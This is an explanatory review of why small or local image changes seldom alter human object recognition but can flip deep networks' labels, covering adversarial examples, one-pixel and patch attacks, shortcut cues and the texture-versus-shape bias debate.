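# Why Small Local Image Changes Rarely Alter Human Object Recognition but Can Mislead Deep Networks

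## What is being compared

Visual object recognition is the ability to tell from an image what object, or what kind of object, it shows. This is harder than it feels, because the light that reaches the eye from a single object varies widely with viewing angle, distance and lighting, and members of one category can look quite unlike each other (Wardle and Baker, 2020, *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain*). Only animals could do it across a broad range of scenes until 2012, when a program named AlexNet won the ImageNet challenge, a yearly contest in labelling photographs, by a wide margin. AlexNet was a deep neural network, which is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units, using many labelled images. Later networks have matched or passed human accuracy on clear photographs.

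People usually still call a cat a cat if its outline becomes ragged, something covers part of it, or another surface replaces its fur. A deep network may switch to a different label, sometimes after a change too faint for people to notice. To study this difference, researchers need a kind of answer that both people and networks can give, and a way to measure the size of each change.

### Category judgements in people

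This report compares category judgements, meaning the everyday category, such as "dog" or "hammer", that a viewer or a network gives to the object in an image. Psychologists call this the basic or entry level of naming. According to *The Time-Course of Visual Categorizations*, Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues proposed in the 1970s that people reach this level before broader terms ("animal") or narrower ones ("terrier"), and adults use its words most spontaneously. Rosch's group also defined it as the most abstract level at which the members of a category still share a common shape. Choosing this level may therefore favour a system that relies on shape.

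Most of the experiments use a brief display followed by a forced choice. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), a fixation square appears for 300 milliseconds, then the image for 200, then a patch of visual noise (the "mask") for another 200. The viewer then has 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 icons, which include a knife, a bear, a truck and a chair, guessing if unsure. Random guessing is correct 6.25% of the time.

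Showing each image for only 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, makes the comparison fairer. Viewers get roughly one glance, and the mask cuts short much of the feedback from later brain areas to earlier ones. The networks in that study have no such feedback, because they pass information in one direction only. The brief display also confines the test to the rapid sorting of objects into categories, which vision scientists call core object recognition. People need very little time for this. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* cites studies in which people grasped much of a picture's meaning from displays as short as 13 milliseconds. *Beyond core object recognition*, however, uses recordings of brain activity to argue that recognising partly covered objects depends on slower, recurrent processing, after the first 100 milliseconds or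 so. A brief masked display may thus understate how well people recognise such objects.

Details vary between laboratories. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested people online on nine animal categories, showing each image for 200 milliseconds with no mask and no time limit on the answer. They included trials showing a plain blue circle or triangle to estimate how often each person clicked at random, and corrected the scores for this.

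The alternative is free naming, common in clinical work, in which the viewer supplies the word. Participants in *The perirhinal cortex and conceptual processing*, which examined patients with brain damage, saw each of 207 objects for two seconds and took as long as they liked to answer. Someone then has to score the answers. The scorers in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia* accepted "coat" for a jacket and "brolly" for an umbrella, but classed "animal" for a rabbit as an error of level and "dog" for a rabbit as an error of meaning. Forced choice avoids these decisions but can miss changes in what people see. If a roughened cat looks like a fox to someone and the list has no fox, that person will probably still click on "cat".

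### Category judgements in networks

A network trained to label images gives a score to every label it has learned. In the standard arrangement, described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016), the scores lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the network's answer. Contests have often used the "top five" rule, which counts an answer as right if the correct label has one of the five highest scores. AlexNet's winning error rate of 16.4%, against 25.8% for the previous year's winner, was a top-five figure. This rule is too lenient for studying stability, because a wrong label can have the highest score without counting as an error.

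The 1,000 labels in the ImageNet contest also do not match everyday words, and more than a hundred of them are breeds of dog. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) assigns these labels to 16 everyday categories, adds up the scores within each, and takes the category with the largest total. Suppose a network gives 0.30 to "tabby cat" and 0.05 to each of ten dog breeds. Its first choice among the original labels is "tabby cat", but its category is "dog", with a total of 0.50. Similarly, a switch from one breed to another changes the first choice but not the category. Whether a network "changed its label" can therefore depend on which list of labels is used. *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry* (2026) still uses the 16-category human data, comparing them with the first choices of 18 networks.

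Three types of network recur in this research. Convolutional networks, such as AlexNet and the later VGG and ResNet families, slide small filters across the image, so a unit in an early layer responds only to a small patch, and later layers combine the results over wider areas. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and, from the first layer on, let information from any patch affect the processing of any other. Vision-language models connect a vision network, the "encoder", to language. In current ones, the encoder feeds a large language model that answers in words, but researchers often also count CLIP, an earlier system that matches images to captions, as a vision-language model. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) write that ResNets led from 2015 to 2020 and that transformers began to rise in 2020. They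 complain that vision scientists kept testing AlexNet long after engineers had stopped using it.

A vision-language model has no fixed list of labels, so the experimenter must choose how to extract a category judgement. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) used two methods that resemble the two human tests. In one, they gave the model a lettered list of categories and asked which best described the image. In the other, they asked for a short description and used a second program to find the closest category. Some descriptions were too general to point to any category, a problem that also arises when scoring people's answers in free naming.

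How closely a network's errors resemble human errors depends partly on the type of network. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared the errors of convolutional networks, vision transformers and vision-language models with those of people on distorted photographs. Vision-language models came closest to people most consistently. Convolutional networks resembled people more than vision transformers did when the distortion was mild, but less when it was severe. People still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them.

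### The size of a change

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 values, three per pixel (red, green and blue). Subtracting each value in the original image from the corresponding value in the altered one gives a list of differences. Three measures of this list appear throughout the literature.

The L0 size is the number of pixels altered. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values differ. The L2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is the straight-line distance between the two images when each is treated as a point. The L-infinity size is the largest difference in any one value.

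Two changes with the same L2 size can be distributed very differently across an image. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a black pixel is three zeros and a white pixel is three ones. A change with an L2 size of 30, spread evenly over all 150,528 values, shifts each one by 30 divided by the square root of 150,528, or about 0.08, which is 8% of the range from dark to light. Turning 300 black pixels white gives the same L2 size, because each pixel changes three values by 1 and so adds 3 to the sum of squares, for a total of 900. Those 300 pixels would fill a square of about 17 by 17, or 0.6% of the image.

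| Change to a 224 by 224 colour image | L0 (pixels) | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 0.01 | 50,176 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Every value shifted by 0.077 | 50,176 | 30 | 0.077 |
| Black square of 17 by 17 pixels turned white | 289 | 29 | 1 |
| Black square of 60 by 60 pixels turned white | 3,600 | 104 | 1 |

None of these numbers measures what a change does to the content of a picture. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a photograph of a goldfinch. A change with an L2 size of 19 can replace the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size spread across the photograph is imperceptible. Such a replacement is possible whenever the object is small in the frame. Carlini and Wagner, who use all three measures, acknowledge that none perfectly captures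 similarity as people perceive it.

Units also differ between papers. Some use pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, and some give L0 as a fraction of the image, so readers may need to convert figures before comparing them across papers.

### Two meanings of "local"

Papers in this field use "local" in two senses. In one, a change is local if it is confined to part of the image. *Regional Image Perturbation Reduces $L_p$ Norms of Adversarial Examples* (2020), for instance, contrasts "localized" changes with "global" ones, which may fall anywhere in the image.

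The other meaning of "local" is geometrical. Each image has 150,528 values, so it is a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions, and the images within a given distance of it form a ball around it. Gaziv and colleagues call a change local when the altered image stays inside a small ball around the original, wherever in the picture the change falls. They give the greatest possible L2 distance between two images as about 388, and the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs as about 130.

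A *local change* affects only a small region or only fine detail. A *low-norm change* has a small total size across all pixels, though it may alter every one of them. A change can be either one without being the other. The white 60 by 60 square in the table covers 7% of the picture and would hardly stop anyone from recognising a large dog behind it, yet its L2 size is 104, most of the distance to an unrelated photograph. A faint pattern over the whole frame can have an L2 size of only 4 without being confined to any region. Evidence that people can still recognise objects after one kind of change therefore doesn't show that they can after the other.

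### Noticing a change and changing the answer

People can notice an alteration without changing their category judgement. A white square on a dog's flank is obvious, but people still see a dog. *DistortBench* (2026) tests whether people and vision-language models can identify the distortion itself. The majority vote of the human participants was right 65.7% of the time, and the best model was right 61.9% of the time. These figures do not measure how stable category judgements are, because someone who cannot identify a distortion may still be certain what the picture shows.

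A person and a network may each put an altered image in its original category or not, and often both do. When Geirhos and Janssen's team removed the colour from photographs, accuracy fell by 4.8% on average for three networks and by 1.9% for people.

Sometimes an image change alters the network's label but not the human's. Wichmann and Geirhos show a photograph of bananas that a ResNet labels as an African crocodile after a computed change of at most 0.01 in any pixel value, though the bananas look the same to a person. Tramèr and colleagues call this failure excessive sensitivity, and it has drawn most of the attention.

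Researchers have also documented the reverse error, in which a small change makes people see a different object but the network keeps its original answer. Altering 20 pixels of a handwritten 3 can turn it into a 5 for human readers, while a network trained to ignore small changes still labels it 3. One network was mathematically guaranteed to be stable under changes up to a certain size. On 50 digits that a researcher had redrawn by hand within that limit, it agreed with human readers only 12% of the time.

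Finally, the person's and the network's answers may both change. They should when a pineapple has replaced the goldfinch, but Gaziv and colleagues found that both can also change after some low-norm image changes computed with the help of specially trained networks. Counting such cases doesn't show whether the person and the network switched to the same new category, so Xu and colleagues score whether two observers fail on the same images and, where both fail, whether they give the same wrong answer.

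"Stable" is a matter of degree. Different viewers may answer differently, so the human result is a proportion, and the experimenter must decide what proportion counts as a change. Tramèr and colleagues required 70% of their readers to agree on a new digit. Image damage also impairs human recognition. Wichmann and Geirhos describe a level of visual noise at which every network in one comparison had fallen to chance, while human viewers were still right 50–60% of the time, far below their near-perfect performance on clean pictures.

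A claim about human stability therefore has to specify the kind of change, its size and the viewing conditions. Gaziv and colleagues estimate that people's judgements withstand *random* changes up to an L2 size of about 30. A change computed to cause errors is a much harder test, and researchers can run it far more easily on a network, whose internal calculations they can inspect, than on a person. Wichmann and Geirhos offer a testable conjecture that no change of 0.01 or less per value will make people call an arbitrary picture, such as the bananas, a crocodile, if they must choose between the two and can view the picture directly for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. They exclude pictures that are already hard or ambiguous, since an error on one of those shows little about the effect of the change. Their limit of 0.01 corresponds to an L2 size of at most 3.9, about an eighth of the 30 that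 Gaziv's group allowed, so human errors at the larger size would not refute the conjecture.

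## How a small local change flips a network's label

### Many small shifts that add up

The simplest program that labels images multiplies each of the 150,528 values in an image by its own weight and adds up the products. If x is the list of values and w is the list of weights, the total is the score s = w·x. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "cat".

Suppose every value shifts by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If values go up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, every shift raises the score. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. A score of −3 then becomes 2.9, which the usual formula for turning such a score into a probability converts from 95% "cat" to 95% "dog". The L2 size of this change is about 1.5, a twentieth of the random change that Gaziv's group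 estimates people can withstand.

The direction of the shifts matters far more than their size. If each value moves up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel. If every weight has magnitude 0.01, a random change of 1/255 per value typically moves the score by about 0.015, which is 1/388 of the worst case. The factor of 388 is the square root of the number of values, so it grows with the size of the image. A classifier can therefore stay accurate under random noise and still fail on a computed change of the same size.

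Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed this linear account when others blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. They first tested it on a one-step classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after a worst-case shift of 0.25 per pixel. That is a large shift, but people can still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white. On an ImageNet photograph, a far smaller shift of 0.007 per value made GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, label a panda as a gibbon.

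A deep network stacks many weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear operation after each. The most common operation leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so the network behaves like a patchwork of linear pieces. Engineers favour such operations because they make training easier, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that these operations also leave networks too linear to resist small shifts that add up. In support, they computed changes as if the network were linear around each image, and these changes raised the error rate of a deeper digit network to 89.4%. Their account also helps to explain why a change computed for one network often misleads another, since networks trained on the same task learn similar weights. When the deep network and a one-step classifier both mislabelled an altered digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. Goodfellow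 and colleagues acknowledged that their hypothesis did not explain all the shared mistakes.

The assumption that a network is one linear function in the neighbourhood of an image is not literally true. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the straight line from an original image to its altered version and found that it crosses many linear pieces. Such lines tend to cross more pieces than lines in random directions. Thousands of small contributions can still push a score the same way if the slopes of neighbouring pieces roughly agree, and the success of changes computed from a single slope suggests that they often do.

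### Predictive patterns that people do not use

The linear account explains how faint shifts can have a large effect, but not why training gives weight to faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that it does so because those patterns predict the label.

Here, a feature is any number computed from an image, such as a measure of furriness. With two categories coded as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y·f(x) over many images is above zero, meaning the feature tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays above zero even after each image is given the small change that lowers y·f(x) the most. A useful feature that fails this second test is "non-robust". Standard training rewards a network only for correct labels, so it does not favor a cat's ears over a faint pattern that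 predicts "cat" equally well.

To check that such patterns exist, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled to people. For instance, they slightly altered a photograph of a dog so that a standard network labelled it "cat", then filed it under "cat", though it still looked like a dog. They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on ordinary photographs with correct labels. In one version they chose each new label at random, and in the other the original category determined the new label, so that all dogs might become cats. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and a subset of ImageNet.

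| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs | Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-subset photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Originals with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new label random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new label fixed by the old category | 43.7% | 64.4% |

If the network trained on the set in the last row had learned from the visible objects, it would call every real dog a cat and get almost everything wrong. Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy of 43.7% means that it learned from the faint changes, and that what it learned also holds for unaltered photographs.

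The two accounts fit together well. Small contributions add up, as Goodfellow's group said, and some of them come from patterns that help a network score well on similar photographs. Because these patterns are in the images and not in a particular network, separately trained networks should learn the same ones. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the set that looks mislabelled. The types that learned most from it were also misled most often by changes computed for the original network. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that every adversarial change works this way, and they cite a researcher who constructed some that do not.

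Researchers still dispute how "real" the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) tested them on networks that learn from images without labels and found them much less useful there, which suggests that they are partly a product of training on labels. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, questioned the claim that people cannot make sense of the patterns. A change computed for one network looks like noise, but when Menn's team averaged the changes that 270 networks produced for the same photograph, a faint negative of the object appeared, such as the outline of a shark. People who saw only the averaged change, with its contrast increased, picked the right category out of 20 in 80.7% of cases. Such changes cut the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to between 32% and 37%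 when applied only within the object's outline, and to between 61% and 69% when applied only to the background. A computed change therefore works partly by weakening evidence that people also use, though too slightly for them to notice.

A third account attributes the weakness to crowding inside the network. ResNet-18 computes its scores for 1,000 ImageNet labels from only 512 numbers. Each label has a direction in this 512-dimensional space, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles to one another, so moving the numbers towards one label also moves them towards or away from others. Researchers call this crowding "superposition". In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) built small networks in which they could control the crowding and calculate the most harmful change from the angles alone. A standard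 search found changes that closely matched the calculated ones, with a similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 is identical. As the angles in separately trained networks became more alike, the share of changes made for one network that also misled another rose from 5% to 98%. They found the same pattern in vision transformers trained on small photographs. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds that the interference builds up because each layer passes its unwanted activity to the next. Stevinson and colleagues regard crowding as sufficient but not necessary for this weakness, and present their account as a complement to the earlier ones.

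### Averaging the evidence from small patches

The explanation so far covers low-norm changes, which may alter every pixel. The linear sum does not explain how a change in one place could have as large an effect. In the example above, turning one black pixel white raises three values by 1 each and changes the score by about 0.03. A small region must have much more influence than that for a confined change to flip the label.

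Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built a network that shows how a small local change can flip a label. BagNet is a ResNet-50 with most of its filters shrunk to a single pixel, so that no unit receives information from more than a small square of the image. The network scores each square for all 1,000 labels, averages each label's scores over all the squares, and picks the label with the highest average. A square contributes the same scores wherever it is in the image and whatever surrounds it, so a picture of five separate wheels on a blank background would give BagNet more evidence for "bicycle" than a photograph of a complete bicycle.

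This is enough to label ImageNet well. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, the correct label was among BagNet's top five 80.5% of the time, about as good as AlexNet. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, or 2.2% of the image, the figure was 87.6%. Because the final step is a plain average, Brendel and Bethge could see which squares decided each label. Some of the best evidence for "tench", a large fish, came from fingers against a greenish background, since anglers pose for photographs with their catch. Green pieces of cucumber led the network to label a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith".

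An average lets one extreme value outweigh many moderate ones. Suppose an image has 100 patches. Ninety-nine show parts of a dog, and each adds 1 to the score for "dog". The other contains something unusual and adds 150 to the score for "toaster". The average is 0.99 for "dog" and 1.5 for "toaster", so the network labels the image "toaster". If each patch had one vote, "dog" would win 99 to 1.

Ordinary photographs rarely contain such a patch, so training does little to correct the weakness. It also seems to be avoidable with little loss of accuracy. In an appendix, Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 if it exceeded a threshold and with 0 otherwise, so that no patch above the threshold counted for more than another. At some thresholds, top-five accuracy was within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original. A later defence called PatchGuard builds on the same idea. It limits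 each unit's input to a small region of the image, so that a planted pattern can corrupt only a few pieces of evidence, and then masks the suspicious ones.

BagNet is deliberately simplified, and other networks resemble it to different degrees. VGG-16 is close to it. Its scores correlate at 0.88 with those of the 33-pixel BagNet, and blanking out two regions more than about 30 pixels apart lowers its score by roughly the sum of the drops from blanking out each one alone. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs to destroy the overall layout but keep local detail, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, although many of the scrambled pictures are hard for people to recognise. Deeper networks combine distant regions more. After Brendel and Bethge masked the 100 small squares that BagNet relied on most, the average probability for the leading label was 0.19 in VGG-16 and 0.39 in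 ResNet-152. The averaging example therefore describes VGG-16 fairly well, but later networks less accurately.

### A single pixel

The smallest possible local change is to a single pixel. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) used only a network's output probabilities to search for a pixel they could replace to change the label. Their most quoted success rates, 64% to 73% of images for three convolutional networks, come from a version of CIFAR-10 that already contained blurred and noisy pictures, including some that the networks had mislabelled before any pixel was changed. On clean CIFAR-10 images that the networks had labelled correctly, the attack succeeded for 23% to 35%. On ImageNet photographs, it changed AlexNet's label for 16% of 150 images, and the new label had an average probability of only 23%.

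The altered pixel's colour values moved by about half of the full range on average, so a viewer who looks closely can see a stray dot on the dog. The change is tiny in L0, which counts the changed pixels, but large in L-infinity, which measures the largest change to any single value. Vulnerable pixels were not especially rare. On the noisier image set, at least one of 100 random pixel replacements per image succeeded for 50% of images with one network, but for only 16% with VGG-16.

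Su and colleagues concluded that an accumulation of many small changes might not be needed to explain why networks are so sensitive. Their result does show that changes needn't accumulate over the whole image to flip a label. But a CIFAR-10 picture has only 1,024 pixels, so each one carries far more of the evidence than a pixel in a large photograph, and many of the images may already have been close to a boundary between labels. The networks also tended to switch to similar labels, mislabeling cats as dogs much more readily than as cars.

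Nearly a decade of further work has not settled how far the result extends. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) covers 32 studies, most of which used small or narrow image sets. Nearly all tested convolutional networks, and almost none gave standard measurements for vision transformers or for the image encoders of systems such as CLIP. Morshed and colleagues warn against taking this gap as evidence that newer networks are safer or more vulnerable.

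### Printed patches and written labels

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown and colleagues (2017) did not try to hide the change. They computed a brightly coloured round pattern, printed it as a sticker, and placed it on a table next to a banana. VGG-16 had labelled the scene "banana", but with the sticker in view it labelled the scene "toaster" with high confidence. The same sticker worked in many scenes because its effect did not depend on what else was in the picture. A person looking at the table sees a banana and an odd sticker. Much as in the averaging example, one small region supplies more evidence for "toaster" than the rest of the scene supplies for "banana".

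How well such patches work now depends heavily on the network. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, placed ten existing patches on 5,000 ImageNet photographs and measured the accuracy of ten networks. Earlier researchers had computed the patches to mislead three older convolutional networks, AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. The results for six of the ten networks were:

| Network | Type | Patches computed for it? | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch |
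|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Convolutional | Yes | 64.6% | 8.4% |
| ResNet-18 | Convolutional | Yes | 76.1% | 29.8% |
| VGG-16 | Convolutional | No | 78.3% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | No | 82.7% | 60.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | No | 85.1% | 82.7% |
| Swin-Tiny | Transformer | No | 85.7% | 83.7% |

Of the ten networks, the two transformers lost only about 2 points of accuracy each, while the five convolutional networks that the patches were not made for lost between 22 and 36. This is good evidence that patches made for old convolutional networks transfer poorly to transformers, but little evidence about how patches made for transformers would perform. A patch also covers part of the picture, which may by itself account for some of the lost accuracy.

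Newer systems are still vulnerable to patches made for them. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tested two models that control a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions, computing a separate patch for each. One model completed 54.4% of its tasks normally and 26.0% when the patch appeared ten times during a run. The other fell from 41.4% to 6.2%. The patches caused failed actions rather than wrong labels, but they are the same kind of local change to an image.

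In a real room or street, a patch has to keep working as the camera moves. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real scenes as 3D computer models and viewed patched objects in them from many positions. A patch that succeeded from the view it was computed for often failed outside a narrow range of angles and distances. The usual shortcut is to paste a flat patch onto a photograph and tilt or resize it, but this can greatly overstate success at close, slanted views. A single photograph that fools a network is therefore weak evidence of how the patch would perform in use.

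Systems that connect images to language can also be misled by written words, without any computed pattern. Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, stuck a handwritten note reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. CLIP learned by matching pictures to captions, and words visible in a picture are often a good guide to its caption. People also read the note, but they still see an apple. Horiba and colleagues describe Dyslexify (2026), which switches off the parts of CLIP that carry written text into its overall summary of the image. This makes CLIP more resistant to misleading labels without retraining, which suggests that it processes written words through fairly distinct internal routes and that those routes normally have too much influence on its answers.

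### Training with a pixel that gives away the category

In all these cases, the images were changed after the network was trained. In *Hiding a Plane with a Pixel*, Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2020) instead changed the training images to see what a network learns when a trivial local cue predicts the category as well as the object does.

The researchers added one coloured pixel to each CIFAR-10 training image. The pixel's position and colour depended on the category, so planes had one kind of pixel and cats another. The objects remained fully visible, so a network could learn to classify the images by the object, the pixel, or both. After training standard convolutional networks on these images, the researchers tested them on new images in three conditions. In the first, the pixel matched the object's category, as in training. In the second, the image had the pixel of a different category,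 such as a plane with the pixel for cats. In the third, there was no added pixel.

The networks did very well when the pixel matched the object's category. When it indicated another category, their accuracy collapsed because they tended to follow the pixel and ignore the object. Without the pixel, they also did much worse than networks trained on the ordinary images. In an earlier version of the work, which Malhotra and Bowers published in 2018, the informative pixel was one of 50,176. Networks also came to depend on faint noise-like masks laid over the whole image when the mask varied with the category. Neither standard techniques for discouraging a network from fitting quirks of its training data nor more lifelike training schedules made the networks favour shape.

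This experiment links the faint patterns that Ilyas's group studied to changes confined to a small area. The added pixel is a predictive feature by their definition, and it is fragile because a single edit reverses its meaning. Here, though, the experimenters planted the cue, so they knew exactly what it was. The experiment shows that nothing in the networks' design or standard training steers them away from such a cue when one is available. It doesn't show that networks trained on ordinary photographs depend on single pixels, because no pixel in those photographs reliably indicates the category.

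The closest tests of people come from a later study, *Feature Blindness* (Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers, 2022), in which adults learned by trial and error to sort unfamiliar objects into made-up categories. Both the overall shape and another cue could predict the category. In one experiment, that cue was a small patch whose colour and position indicated the category. Most participants learned the shape and overlooked the patch, even when the patch was more reliable. When the objects had no consistent shape or other global property, people largely failed to learn the categories, even though the local cue still predicted them. Convolutional networks given the same task preferred the non-shape cues and relied on them more as they became more predictive.

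The comparison is somewhat uneven because adults have a lifetime of visual experience. To partly address this, the researchers started with a network already trained to favour shape and retrained only its final step. The network still relied on the non-shape cues. People who overlooked the patch also missed a more reliable way to answer correctly.

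## Texture and local shape as the cues networks use

Ordinary photographs have no planted cues, so researchers have to work out what a network uses by altering the picture and recording how the network's answers change. Brendel and Bethge used their BagNet model to show that small squares of an image hold enough evidence to label most of ImageNet. But a small square from a photograph of a cat may contain both texture (a pattern that repeats across a surface, such as fur) and local shape (such as the corner of an ear). Since 2018, researchers have argued over how much each contributes.

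### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, first tried removing texture. Four convolutional networks that labelled photographs of objects almost perfectly did far worse than people on black silhouettes of the same objects, and the gap was wider for drawings of their edges. That result is ambiguous, because a network trained only on photographs may fail on drawings just from unfamiliarity. The team therefore made images that still looked somewhat like photographs but combined the shape of one category with the texture of another.

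Researchers used style transfer, which relies on a trained network to separate shape from texture. A program records how strongly the network's units respond at each place in a photograph of a cat. It also records which units tend to respond together in a photograph of elephant skin, regardless of place. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image until the image roughly matches both records, which produces a cat with the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50 labeled the original photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71%. Its top three labels for the cat with elephant skin were "Indian elephant" (64%), "indri", a lemur (26%), and "black swan" (10%).

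The shapes came from 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories. The textures came from 48 pictures, three for each category. Bottles have no distinctive surface, so the "texture" of a bottle was a picture of many bottles side by side. The researchers kept only source pictures that all four networks labelled correctly. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, but did not score the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category.

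After practising on 320 ordinary photographs, ten people viewed all 1,280 images in a dark booth with their heads on a chin rest. Each trial used the same 200-millisecond display, mask and 16 icons as the 2017 experiment by Geirhos and Janssen's team. (The main text of the 2018 paper gives a display time of 300 milliseconds, but only the appendix's 200 fits the stated trial length.) Participants were asked to click on the category they saw and told that no answer was right or wrong.

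An answer could name the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that name one of the two:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network's answer matches the shape in 300 images, the texture in 600 and neither in 300, its shape bias is 300 ÷ 900, or 33%, because answers that match neither are excluded. People's shape bias was 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

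The team ran two checks. In the first, they told a new group of people to ignore the texture, and this group answered almost exactly as the original group had. Another group, told to ignore the shape and report the texture, still showed a substantial shape bias, which the team took as a sign that people find shape very hard to ignore. In the second check, they filled plain silhouettes with texture instead of using style transfer. People again favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was weaker, an early sign that the score depended on how the images were made.

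### Training on stylised images

Geirhos and colleagues suspected that the training photographs were responsible for the networks' reliance on texture, since training does not push a network to learn much else if texture is enough to label the photographs well. To test this, they used style transfer to repaint every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. Texture then no longer predicted the label, but the object's shape mostly survived. They used a different style transfer method for the test images so that a network could not do well on the test merely by learning the quirks of one program.

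A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs had the correct label among its top five for only 16.4% of the stylised images. After training on stylised images, the same design reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs. A BagNet limited to squares of 9 by 9 pixels reached 70.0% on photographs, but only 10.0% on stylised images even after training on them. Stylising had evidently removed most of the useful evidence from small patches. Training on stylised images also raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the cue-conflict test from 22% to 81%.

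The design of a ResNet-50 therefore allows it to go by shape, but how much the network gained from doing so is less clear. Compared with the ordinary network, the one trained only on stylised images coped better with noise and low contrast, neither of which was in its training images, but worse with blur. Across a standard set of 15 kinds of image damage, its error score was 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network's 76.7, so a high shape bias did not by itself make the network more resistant to damage in general. Its first choice was also right for only 60.2% of clean photographs, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network. Training on both stylised and ordinary images lowered the error score to 69.3 with little loss of accuracy.

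### Preference and ability

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) reject the conclusion that these scores seemed to support. When shape and texture conflict in an image, the test shows which cue the network follows, but the network may follow that cue simply because it is more conspicuous. A network could classify such an image by its texture and still rely mostly on shape to recognise a cat in an ordinary image.

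They also criticise the images and the procedure. The borrowed texture includes colour and pieces of contour, so a "clock texture" made of many clocks is full of circles. Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so a network that adds up evidence across the picture will find more evidence for the texture than for the shape. The icons that people clicked showed the categories' overall shapes, which may have biased unsure viewers towards shape.

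*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for some of these complaints. The team had 88 people identify shapes and textures from the cue-conflict set. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, people agreed at 0.73 on the shapes but only 0.29 on the textures. Part of the human score of 95.9% may therefore reflect trouble identifying the texture. This could also explain why people so often gave the shape when Geirhos's team asked for the texture. Kim and colleagues also compared how accurately networks recognised each category's shape in stylised images, edge drawings and silhouettes. Accuracy on the stylised images tracked accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so what the test counts as "shape" is largely local shape.

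The ratio also doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that names the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names the shape in 8% and the texture in 2%. Kim and colleagues instead presented each cue in separate images and scored how high the correct label ranked among all the network's labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and about even, at 0.49, on theirs. They had picked categories that made the two cues similarly easy to recognise, which partly explains the near-even result. Even so, the difference between the two scores means that the measured preference depends on the test as well as the network.

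On a small set of cue-conflict images, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision encoders relied mostly on texture, while encoders trained with help from language relied more on shape.

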